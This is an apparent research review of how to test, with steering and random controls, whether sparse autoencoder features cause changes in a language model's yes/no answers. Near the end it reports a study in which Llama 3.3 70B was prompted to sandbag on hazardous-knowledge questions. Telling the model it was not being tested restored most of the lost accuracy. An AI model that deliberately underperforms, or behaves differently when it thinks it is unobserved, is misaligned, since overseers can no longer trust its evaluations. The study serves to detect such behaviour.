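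Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear probe and a small neural-network probe to predict a review's sentiment from the features. They computed attributions for the probes' outputs, then steered GPT-2 with each of 116 features and measured the change in its margin. For the neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. This agreement was not evidence that any of the methods was right, because all three agreed much less with the measured effects. Their correlations with the size of the effect were between 0.20 and 0.28, and their correlations with its signed value were indistinguishable from zero.

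The two October studies conflict less than they seem to. The study of discovery scores computed gradients through the language model itself, so they measured the model's sensitivity. Xie and Al-Moubayed's attributions explain a probe, and a feature can matter a great deal to a probe without having much influence on GPT-2. To predict a change in the decision margin, a tester should therefore take the gradient of that margin, not of a classifier trained to imitate the decision.

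The two studies disagree about probe weights. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's film-review study, the linear probe's weights predicted the direction of the effect better than any attribution method did, with a correlation of 0.41, but did not predict its size. In the study of discovery scores, the probe's sign was usually wrong. Differences in design could explain this. Xie and Al-Moubayed fitted one probe to all the features together and steered only at the last token, the one the probe had seen. The other study fitted a separate probe to each feature and ablated at nearly every token. Probe weights may be a reasonable guide to direction when the probe and the intervention cover the same tokens, but the evidence for this is limited to one small model and one task.

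Averaging over prompts can also obscure the sign of a feature's effect, since a feature that pushes towards "wonderful" on average may do the opposite in a particular sentence. When Xie and Al-Moubayed looked only at features active in a given sentence, SHAP values computed for that sentence correlated weakly but positively with the signed effects of ablation (0.14 for the linear probe). Values averaged over 2,000 sentences correlated negatively (−0.31).

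The study also compared sentences before and after a known edit. When the edit added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a feature the edit had changed above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When the edit deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, it did so only 52% of the time, hardly better than chance, even though GPT-2's margin moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, each too small to detect. If so, finding no change after ablating one feature does not show that the model lacks the information.

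Predicting how changing one feature affects other features is a separate problem from predicting how it affects the answer. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of SAEs on small models. Standard attribution graphs, which use gradients to predict how features in one layer affect those in the next, miss these changes because they keep the set of active features fixed. Li's correction updates the set, which cut the typical error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121 on one pair of SAEs. But the corrected graph was less accurate than the standard one at predicting how the model's preference between a singular and a plural verb would change.

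### Features that point towards "Yes"

Direct logit attribution can be a misleading score for yes/no questions, even though it measures how far a feature pushes directly towards "Yes" or "No". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows this with an experiment on Gemma 3 27B. The paper added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to the model's internal state and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A second language model judged from the reply whether Gemma had reported one. Gemma never reported an injected thought when there was no injection.

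The study used transcoders instead of SAEs. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, which processes each token separately. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP does to the model's state. Both use a sum of a few features, each with an activation and a decoder direction, so clamping works the same way.

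The researchers ranked the transcoder features by direct logit attribution and took the 200 highest and 200 lowest. While injecting a concept, they ablated features from each set by clamping each feature to the activation it had without the injection, rather than to zero.

Ablating the 200 features that pointed most strongly towards "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection, but ablating fewer than 200 of those that pointed towards "No" cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the reverse experiment, copying the "No" features' activations from runs with an injection into runs without one made the model report an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials, while copying those of the "Yes" features almost never did.

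Ablating features for "No" led to fewer reports of an injected thought because the ablation clamped them to their uninjected values. These features keep the model at its default answer of "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection suppresses them, and the clamp turns them back up. Ablating them to zero could well have increased the reports.

The signal that suppresses the "No" features comes from earlier layers, where hundreds of thousands of features each contribute a little. Lowering detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required ablating about 441,000 of them. These earlier features affect the answer through the "No" features, so a ranking by alignment with the words "Yes" and "No" largely misses them. Several of the top "Yes" features respond to interjections and emphatic phrases in informal text. The injection activates them, but the model's answer does not seem to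 depend on them.

This result comes from one model and one unusual question, and the judge read whole replies, so it does not give a flip rate for the yes/no margin. It does show that a high score for pushing towards an answer doesn't guarantee that a feature will change the output, even when the score uses the model's exact answer words. Features at both ends of the ranking looked equally promising until the authors intervened on them.

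### Wording mistaken for reasoning

Contrastive scores can pick up wording instead of the property of interest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined this using the 100 features that best separated step-by-step solutions from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Earlier studies had treated features found this way as reasoning features.

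For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which counts as a small effect. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what activated it, then texts without reasoning that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. None of the 248 met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test was strict, since a feature had to withstand up to ten rounds of attempts to find counterexamples. Ma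 and colleagues acknowledge that many features together might still represent reasoning.

They offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour wording. Suppose that reasoning text always produces the same cue, of size 1 in one direction, along with a varied component of the same total size spread over 100 other directions. In each of those directions, the varied component has a typical size of only 0.1. Training an SAE with a sparsity penalty λ has roughly the effect of shrinking every value by λ/2 and setting anything smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.6, the results are:

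cue: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

varied component: about 99.7% of its values fall below 0.3 and become zero

The SAE keeps most of the cue and almost none of the rest, although the two started out equally large. This is a simplified model of an SAE that already has the right directions, so it shows only a possible cause.

A feature that detects wording could still change the model's answers. Ma and colleagues ran only a small test of this, adding each of the top three features to Gemma 3 12B at twice its maximum activation. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell for two of the features and stayed the same for the third. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give about 25%, so the two scores below that suggest that the model often failed to give a usable answer, which is different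 from reasoning badly.

Features that cleanly separate two sets of texts can also have side effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so that wording could not vary in unknown ways. Most SAE features predicted only one of the four properties, but steering with the best feature for one property often changed several others. Clamping a feature may therefore affect more than the intended decision, even if a contrastive score identified the feature correctly.

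### Matching the ranking to the purpose

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared activations and gradients most broadly, across 15 tasks and ten models. They built a single direction for each concept from contrasting examples, such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence, rather than ranking SAE features. Directions built from gradients were best at changing the output, far better than features from existing SAEs, while directions built from activations were best at detecting the concept.

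The SAE studies show the same division. Contrastive scores and probes are suitable for monitoring, where a feature only has to indicate that something is present, but they are a poor basis for choosing what to clamp. For explaining the answers a model already gives, the evidence favours attribution computed separately for each prompt from the model's decision margin. The gradient is better for choosing small changes that push the model towards a different answer, because it also covers inactive features. For strong clamps, it is safer to amplify each candidate feature and measure the result, as the output score and token confidence do.

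It is less clear which of these methods is best for steering. Token confidence beat the output score in the one study that compared them, but the inventors of token confidence ran that study. None of the comparisons described here tests either method against attribution on the same features and task. These comparisons also didn't count how often clamping each method's top-ranked features flipped a yes/no answer while the output stayed coherent.

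## Choosing the strength, the layer and the number of features

After using a ranking to pick candidate features, a tester has to choose which layer and tokens to clamp them at, how strongly, and how many to clamp at once. The result depends on these settings as well as on the feature. For example, clamping a feature can change no answers at one strength but make the model repeat a single word at a slightly higher one.

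### The layer

Each SAE belongs to one layer, so choosing a layer also limits the choice of features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE of about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Judging from individual examples rather than measurements, steering seemed to work best in the middle layers, while it tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and had little influence in late ones.

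Khan and colleagues measured how layer depth affects refusals. They added one feature at a time on 100 safety-related prompts and looked for the smallest coefficient, from a list of values up to 20, that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, 12% of features never reached that threshold at layer 20 and 27% never reached it at layer 22. In the 9B model, 3% never reached it at layer 20, about halfway through the network, and 46% never reached it at layer 36, near the end. Depth mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B, where all 300 features reached the threshold at both layers tested.

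Khan and colleagues left layer 24 of the 2B model out of their main analysis because so many outputs there were incoherent. They attribute this to the larger activations at that layer, which made every coefficient they tested about 2.5 times as strong as at layer 22. Their comparison of layers therefore partly reflects differences in steering strength.

For yes/no questions, it makes sense to try several layers from the middle onwards. Arad and colleagues' results seem to support steering at later layers, since the features that put their own words into the text were mostly in the last third of the network. But a late feature can be good at inserting words without affecting a decision that earlier layers have already made.

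### The token positions

A clamp can apply at every token or only at the one where the tester reads the answer, usually the last token of the prompt. Clamping only there does not change how the model processes the question, and suits features that contribute to the final choice between "Yes" and "No". But it can miss features that matter earlier in the prompt. For example, if a feature marks a word in the statement as wrong, later layers may pass that information to the end of the prompt, and clamping the feature at the last token would not affect this.

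Clamping at every token reaches such features, but it also changes how the model processes the question. Anthropic suggested steering only the tokens of the response. Taken literally, this can't change a one-word answer, because the model computes the first word of its response at the last token of the prompt. The clamp has to include that token, and it has to continue while the model writes if the tester also wants to judge a written explanation.

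The same push is stronger at some tokens than at others, relative to the model's activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* adds its directions at every token, including the markers of the chat format. In Qwen3 1.7B, the average norm (length) of the activation vector was about 1,577 over the prompt and 840 over the response. A push of 1,000 is 63% of the average norm in the prompt but 119% in the response.

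### The target value and its unit

The scale of activations differs between models and layers, so a coefficient that visibly changes Llama's output would have no noticeable effect on Qwen's. The steering-grid study set its range of coefficients by the norm at the steered layer: up to 1,000 in either direction for Qwen, 400 for Gemma 2 2B (norm 772) and 10 for Llama 3.1 8B (norm 35). A target of 10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and layer.

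Many researchers instead express the target as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, which ties it to values the feature takes. But a single odd token can distort this unit. Ronge and colleagues found features that reach their maximum only on the marker that opens every text. One of them, labelled as responding to monetary values, has a maximum of 156. Five times that maximum would be 780, which does not measure how strongly the feature responds to money.

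Setting the strength relative to the activation norm avoids that problem, but no single multiple of the norm works everywhere. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the added vector often needs a norm similar to or greater than the activation's. The Eiffel Tower project got its best results on Llama 3.1 8B at about half the typical norm.

In that project, the right strength also depended on the prompt. The main feature, in layer 15, had a highest recorded activation of 4.77. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11. Above 20, about four times the feature's maximum, the output was almost always gibberish, although Anthropic had used five to ten times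 the maximum on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Ronge and colleagues saw similarly abrupt changes. With a feature for the health effects of coffee at a coefficient of 5, Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee. At 6 it named hot tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. Other features had no visible effect below 10. With a tennis feature, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer at 1 and to tennis only at 2. These are single completions, but the tennis case points to a problem for yes/no tests. At 1, the feature disturbed the model without steering it towards tennis. A yes/no question has only one other valid answer, so such a disturbance would look like a successful flip.

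Khan and colleagues tried to predict the required strength from the SAE's weights alone. For each feature, they averaged the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Features with higher averages tended to need smaller coefficients, and the strongest rank correlation was −0.546, in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. This is probably because pushing along one direction also pushes along any direction close to it. If the cosine between two directions is 0.4, a push of 10 along one moves the state by 4 along the other. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average direction of the refusal features as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features were.

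This helps a tester decide which features to try first, but not what strength to use. A regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in the required coefficient. The correlation was weaker on Llama (at most −0.266), and on Qwen3 8B it disappeared among the features that could be steered. A crowded feature's influence may also come from its neighbours, which would make it a poor choice for testing what that one feature does. Khan and colleagues did not test side effects.

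### Why the usable range is narrow

The clamp must be strong enough to push the decision margin across zero, or the answer won't change. If the clamp is too strong, it creates a state unlike those the later layers were trained to process, and the output can become incoherent.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured both sides of this trade-off, mainly on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For a pair of opposing answers, they define

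preference = log(P₁/P₂)

utility = log[(P₁ + P₂)/(1 − P₁ − P₂)]

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two answers. With "Yes" and "No" as the answers, preference is the decision margin, and utility shows how much of the total probability the two answers hold together. In the earlier case of 5% for "Yes" and 2% for "No", preference is +0.9 and utility is −2.6.

As Xu and colleagues increased the strength, preference rose nearly linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest close to zero strength and fell in both directions. They suggest it fell because steering moved the model's state out of the region that later layers can decode. Their curves fit this account well, but they assumed the region exists and did not observe it. The experiments used dense steering and changes to the model's weights, not SAE features. If clamping follows the same pattern, a margin that starts very negative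 may level off before it reaches zero, in which case no strength would flip the answer.

A second explanation needs no breakdown in the later layers. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which steering changes every token's logit in a straight line. If token z gains sₐ per unit of strength and has probability p, its probability changes at the rate

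p × (sₐ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average gain over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. As strength grows, the tokens with the largest gains take more of the probability, and s̄ rises. A token's probability starts to fall once s̄ exceeds its gain, so most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then decline. Only the tokens with the largest gain keep becoming more likely. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory's predictions.

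In a constructed example, "No" has a logit of 1 at every strength. The logit for "Yes" starts at 0 and rises by 1 per unit of strength, while the logit for an unrelated token starts at −5 and rises by 2.

| Strength | Margin (Yes − No) | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Unrelated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 2 | +1 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 4 | +3 | 71% | 4% | 26% |
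| 6 | +5 | 27% | 0.2% | 73% |

"Yes" is the most likely token only at strengths between 1 and 5. Above 5, the margin keeps growing while the model becomes less likely to say "Yes". If "No" had started at 3, the usable range would have been 3 to 5. If it had started at 6, there would have been no usable range, because the unrelated token would have overtaken "Yes" before "Yes" overtook "No".

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that the position of the peak depends on the prompt, which fits what was seen in the Eiffel Tower project. One response is to set the strength separately for each input. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) starts from a common coefficient and searches nearby for the largest value whose output doesn't end in a repeated passage or reach the length limit.

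### Anthropic's range for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's October 2024 evaluation was an early attempt to measure a usable range of steering factors. The researchers varied the factor between −20 and 20 for each of the 29 features and recorded accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For all 29, accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell more steeply outside that range. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) reports mostly the same range on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. In the appendix's example, with a gender-bias feature at 5, the model completed a sentence about a nurse and added a remark about women in the profession. At 12, outside the range, it rambled about men in elementary teaching instead.

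Ronge and colleagues object that such a test shows only where steering does no damage. A feature with no influence on the model would pass at any strength. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic set the range, although the evaluation found effects within that range.

Clamping a feature can also affect subjects other than the one it represents, and a tester who measures only one decision would miss these side effects. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in question answering, moving the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. Raising a feature for balanced perspectives from 0 to 5 lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%.

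A range based on knowledge questions may also be too wide. *Steering at the Source* (2026) used dense steering to give Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B different character traits, and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the coherence of the text. Falls in knowledge or fluency scores did not predict the loss of coherence. Anthropic's figures are therefore more useful as a historical record than as a guide to settings for other models.

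### Clamping several features together

A dictionary often contains several features that seem to represent the same concept. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee-related features in a single layer of Llama, and could not tell them apart by testing them on words chosen to fit each feature's description. Clamping only one may leave the same information in the others, which is a reason to clamp them together.

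But every added feature moves the state further from normal. If k decoder directions have length 1 and each receives the same push c, the total push has length

c × √(k + 2S)

where S is the sum of the cosines between all pairs of directions. When the directions are at right angles, S is zero and the length is c√k, by Pythagoras' theorem. Three features then disturb the state 1.7 times as much as one, ten features 3.2 times and a hundred features ten times. Directions that partly agree add up faster. The steering-grid study used three Qwen features with cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, which gives a factor of 1.91. Its three Gemma features were almost exactly at right angles, with a factor of 1.72.

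The study steered Gemma with these three features together and with one of them alone. It used three control prompts unrelated to the features: a tomato soup recipe, how a car engine works and how to change a flat tyre. An output counted as degenerate if it had fewer than 20 characters, repeated a word at least six times in a row or repeated a character at least 21 times in a row.

| Coefficient | Degenerate, three features | Degenerate, one feature |
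|---|---|---|
| −400 | 44.4% | 0% |
| −200 | 2.8% | 0% |
| +100 | 0% | 0% |
| +200 | 58.3% | 0% |
| +400 | 100% | 38.9% |

At +200, the single feature did no damage that this check could detect, while the three together broke more than half of the outputs. The soup recipe, for example, filled with variations on the word "human".

The joint push at +200 does damage partly because of its size. Its length is about 345, and the single feature also caused damage at 400. But size can't be the only cause, since random directions of length 345 broke only 1.7% of control outputs. On Llama, the study compared joint and single steering at the same total length. When it suppressed the features, the joint push broke 20.8% of outputs and the single push 12.5%, but the samples were small and the difference is well within their uncertainty. When it amplified them, neither push triggered the check, but the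 joint push reduced the variety of words much more. The evidence for a joint effect beyond size is therefore mixed.

Clamping more features may not help much. The Eiffel Tower project found 19 features for the landmark and tuned the strengths of eight of them, spread over four layers. This worked only marginally better than clamping one well-chosen feature. The text became more fluent but mentioned the tower slightly less. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed better settings. A tester who wants to clamp k features can divide each push by √k, which keeps the total push roughly constant if the feature directions are at right angles, and compare the result with one feature at full strength.

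### Separate prompts for tuning and reporting

Settings that work on one model are a poor guide to the next. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* predicted, before its tests on Llama, that joint steering would do its damage when it amplified the features, as on Gemma, and that the text would keep its normal variety of words. Instead, the variety collapsed both when the features were amplified and when they were suppressed. Testers therefore have to try many combinations of strength, layer and number of features, and if they report the best combination's result on the same questions they used to choose it, chance will inflate that result.

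Suppose a tester tries five layers, two choices of token position, eight strengths and four feature counts, which makes 320 combinations, and that each combination has a 10% chance of flipping the answer to any given question. On 50 questions, the average combination flips five answers. If the results are independent, the best of the 320 will typically flip about 12, an apparent rate of 24%, even though it is no better than the others. Its expected rate on new questions is still 10%. Real combinations overlap, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

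The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of questions, fix them, and report the flip rate on another. The Eiffel Tower project split about 800 instructions this way, half for tuning and half for the final evaluation. The final set should also exclude the questions used to rank the features, because the ranking can overfit to them too.

Setting the strength separately for each question requires more care, because almost any feature may change an answer at some strength. A search that stops at the first strength that flips the answer will therefore find flips that mean little. The rule for choosing the strength should not depend on which answer the model gives.

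## Random-feature and random-direction controls

Because almost any disturbance can flip a close decision, a flip alone doesn't show that the chosen features mattered. In a random-feature control, the tester applies the same intervention to randomly drawn features on the same prompts and counts how often the answer flips. A random-direction control uses random vectors instead of SAE features. If the chosen features flip 30% of answers and random ones flip 25%, disturbance alone could account for most of the flips.

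### What the control must match

The comparison is fair only if the random intervention disturbs the model about as much as the real one. An experiment on ten chosen features should be compared with random sets of ten, since every extra feature moves the model's internal state further. It also matters whether the random features are active on the prompt, because ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

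Most randomly chosen features are inactive on any given token. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) uses SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features, of which about 71 are active on a typical token. A random feature therefore has a 0.4% chance of being active, and ten random features are all inactive about 96% of the time. Ablating inactive features leaves the output unchanged, unless the method replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which also drops the error term. The control would therefore produce almost no flips on any model, and even a weak effect from the chosen features would look specific. A proper control for ablation draws from features that are active on the same prompt at similar strength, because ablating a feature with an activation of 8 removes sixteen times as much as ablating one at 0.5.

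Clamping to a high target creates the opposite bias. If the target is 10, a chosen feature already at 7 rises by only 3, while an inactive random feature rises by the full 10. The comparison then understates how much the chosen feature's effect differs from a random feature's.

Two sets of features can produce total changes of different sizes even when every feature is pushed by the same amount. Ten pushes of length 1 have a combined length of about 3.2 if their directions are at right angles, as random directions nearly are, but 6.1 if their average pairwise cosine is 0.3, as it might be for features related to one concept. The tester should rescale each random set so that its total change has the same norm as the chosen set's.

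Equal norms still don't guarantee equal disturbance, because a model is far more sensitive to some directions than to others. In the steering-grid study, for example, three Gemma features together broke far more outputs than random directions of the same length did. A more direct measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. If the tokens had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on before the intervention and q₁, q₂ and so on after it, then

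KL = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

The divergence is zero when nothing changes. If an intervention turns a 70–30 split between two tokens into 48–52, it is about 0.10.

To match interventions by KL, a tester measures the divergence on unrelated text and adjusts each random direction's strength until it equals that of the real one. For small pushes, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, give the approximation

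KL ≈ ½ × c² × s

where c is the strength and s is the output's sensitivity to that direction. Doubling the strength therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. A random direction that produces 0.025 at a strength of 10 needs a strength of about 20 to reach 0.10.

The text for this measurement must not include the test questions. Matching the divergence on those questions would make the random directions change the yes/no answers about as much as the real one, removing the difference that the control is meant to detect. Under KL matching, a direction with little influence may also need a very large push to reach the target divergence, so it makes sense to report a norm-matched control as well.

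### How many random sets are needed

A single random set may happen to be unusually weak or strong, so testers need to compare the chosen features with many. With B random sets, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well)/(B + 1)

If the chosen set were no different from the B random sets, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 sets. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give.

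With only one random set, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, so a higher flip rate than that set's could easily be chance. The minimum falls to 0.05 with 19 random sets and to 0.01 with 99. Testing more questions makes each set's flip rate more precise, but it doesn't lower these minimums, which depend only on the number of random sets.

Testing several hypotheses requires more random draws. A tester who examines 20 features separately and corrects for this by multiplying each p-value by 20 needs at least 399 draws to get a corrected p-value of 0.05. Random sets must also get the same tuning as the chosen set. If the tester tries 40 combinations of layer and strength for the chosen features and keeps the best, they should do the same for each random set.

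Harshavardhan's study is an example of how easily a test can have too few draws. Harshavardhan identified "rival" features, pairs whose activations are negatively correlated across prompts, and steered along the difference between their decoder directions at the last token in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B. Each of 20 pairs was tested on 50 questions to which the model gave varied answers, and any change in the output counted as a flip. At the lowest strength, the mean flip rate was 0.20 for the rivalry directions and 0.14 for random steering, an average of 10 questions versus 7 out of 50. The rivalry direction had the higher rate in 15 of the 20 pairs. Its advantage weakened at the highest strength.

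The rivalry directions won 15 of 20 comparisons against the same random control, the average of ten random vectors rescaled to length 1. That average is itself just a random direction, so the study had in effect one control instead of ten. If the control was no different in kind from the 20 rivalry directions, it would still rank 16th or lower out of 21 about 29% of the time. Had the comparisons been independent, the probability of winning 15 of 20 by luck would have been about 2%. Steering with each of the ten vectors separately would have been a better test. The result also covers any change of wording, so it is weak evidence about flips from one valid answer to the other.

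### SteerCheck

Luo and colleagues ran a much larger test. They studied dense steering rather than SAE features, but their controls would work for either. They averaged the activation differences between pairs of contrasting examples to get a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken claims. They then added this direction to layer 28 of Qwen3 14B and measured the decision margin on 128 forced-choice questions.

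They compared this direction with three families of random directions, with 320 draws from each:

- **Isotropic** directions point anywhere in the space of activations with equal probability.
- **PCA** directions lie within the eight dimensions in which the model's activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomised** directions use the same pairs as the real one, but a coin toss for each pair decides whether to reverse its difference before averaging. This is meant to remove the link with sycophancy and keep everything else about the construction.

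Each direction's strength was set so that the KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. The search for the strength used only those prompts, so performance on the test questions could not affect the strength chosen.

An earlier run with 100 draws per family could not have reached significance. Luo and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01 after the Holm correction for multiple tests, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3. Even if no random direction had matched the real one, the corrected value would have been 3/101, or about 0.03. With 320 draws, the lowest possible corrected value is 3/321, just under 0.01.

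The real direction raised the margin by an average of 4.23.

| Random family | Effect at the 95th percentile | Draws that beat the real direction | Corrected p-value | Draws with a cosine of 0.5 or more to the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The real direction passed against the isotropic and PCA controls but failed against the sign-randomised controls. Luo and colleagues had set the 0.01 threshold in advance and kept the failure as their conclusion.

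The isotropic directions raised the margin by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the real effect. Random disturbance therefore pushed the answers toward one side here instead of averaging out to zero. Without a control, a researcher running a yes/no test could mistake such a push for the effect of the chosen features.

Steering also had the wrong effect on some questions, which the average did not show. To check the questions where steering worked worst, Luo and colleagues required the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects to beat the random families too. That effect was −1.5, so the direction moved the margin the wrong way by at least 1.5 on at least seven questions, and it failed this check against all three families. They had not measured the check's sensitivity, and they treat the result as a failure to show specificity rather than proof that there is none.

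### Why the sign-randomised control was so hard to beat

The four sign-randomised directions that beat the real one had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. They were similar to the real direction, so their success does not show that unrelated directions work equally well.

In the extreme case where every pair gives the same difference, reversing some of the differences at random shortens their average but keeps it on the same line. Once the tester rescales it, the "random" direction is either the original or its exact reverse.

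In real data, the differences agree only partly. Luo and colleagues measure the agreement with a quantity A. They compare the typical size of each difference's component along the mean direction u with the typical length of the whole difference:

A = rms(dᵢ · u)/rms(length of dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, and rms is the root mean square. A approximates the standard deviation of the cosine between the randomised directions and the real one. For the tested direction, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions. Adding pairs doesn't reduce the standard deviation, because the part along u and the total length both shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. Across 21 combinations of layer and dataset on two related series of Qwen models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.440 to 0.921.

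Partial alignment with the real direction was enough for a large effect. Among all 960 random directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the real direction's effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.7 had 91%. At a cosine of about −0.9 the effect was −80%, and exactly reversing the real direction lowered the margin by 3.90. The effect therefore depends on direction and isn't just a result of disturbing the model. But outperforming isotropic directions doesn't show that the chosen direction is unique, since many others that only loosely resemble it do nearly as well. Luo and colleagues analysed the cosines after seeing the main result, and only for one behaviour in one layer of one model.

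The isotropic control is therefore a minimum requirement, since it shows only that the effect exceeds that of an arbitrary push. Repeating the construction with scrambled labels is a stricter test, but a failure is hard to interpret if some draws nearly duplicate the original direction. Reporting each draw's cosine with the original alongside its effect addresses this problem, whereas discarding the near-duplicates afterwards would invalidate the p-value. For SAE features, a comparable control would shuffle the "Yes" and "No" labels on the ranking prompts, rank the features again and clamp the new top-ranked features. The tester would then report how many of the original features reappear and how closely the other new features align with the originals.

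Some directions pass the test. Luo and colleagues applied a version with 999 draws per family to a direction that makes a model continue English text in French, and the direction passed on both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for less toxic text passed on DeepSeek but not on Qwen. None of these three results held when they allowed for a slight violation of the assumption behind the randomisation. They recommend testing artificial directions of known alignment before reporting a negative result, to find out how large an effect must be for the test to detect it.

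Random directions can't show what a successful direction does. Luo and colleagues therefore tested each of 64 science facts twice, once with a user who was wrong about it and once with a user who was right. Steering raised the score with the mistaken user on both models and both measures. In three of those four cases, it lowered the score with the correct user, as if the direction made the model contradict people in general. But human raters who read the models' free answers found better factual correction on DeepSeek, where the rate of correct facts rose by 17 percentage points with the mistaken user and didn't fall with the correct one. On Qwen it rose by less than 2 points. A yes/no test can likewise include both questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and questions whose correct answer is "No". A feature that merely favours the word "Yes" would improve accuracy on the first group and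 reduce it on the second.

A further study used new directions and 1,024 new test items. Steering still raised the margin on Qwen by an average of 0.37, but it did not reliably improve accuracy on any of the three models tested.

### Near neighbours and hand-picked features

Random features drawn from an SAE can also overlap in meaning with the chosen ones, since several features may represent the same concept.

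Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, show that the exact ranking of features can matter little. They steered Gemma 2 2B with the 100 features that a contrastive score ranked highest. They then replaced the bottom 50 of these with 50 random features from ranks 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the mixed sets steered better than the original top 100. This experiment measures how much results vary among plausible selections. It does not test against random features, because half of each set was fixed and the other half still ranked high among thousands. A small advantage for one selection over another could fall within that variation.

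Liu and colleagues also found low-ranked features that closely matched the direction of a probe trained for the same task. When they selected features partly for similarity to the top ones, success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, though by only 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. Researchers who use random features as a control should therefore report how similar those features are to the chosen ones, because a similar feature may also affect the decision.

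Choosing "unrelated" features by their labels is even riskier. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag (perform below its ability) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. The experimenters picked five features related to deception or testing, five related to expertise and five that seemed unrelated. They steered with each feature at four strengths and measured how much of the lost accuracy it restored.

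| Intervention | Lost accuracy restored | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "random selection probability word problems" | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Suppress "intentional misrepresentation of true capability" | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Amplify "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text" | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Add a sentence telling the model it is not being tested | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The best feature came from the group chosen to be unrelated. It may not be unrelated, since a feature for random selection could plausibly affect how a model picks among options. When a hand-picked control steers the model's decisions, nobody can tell whether it was a poor control or whether the main result is an artefact.

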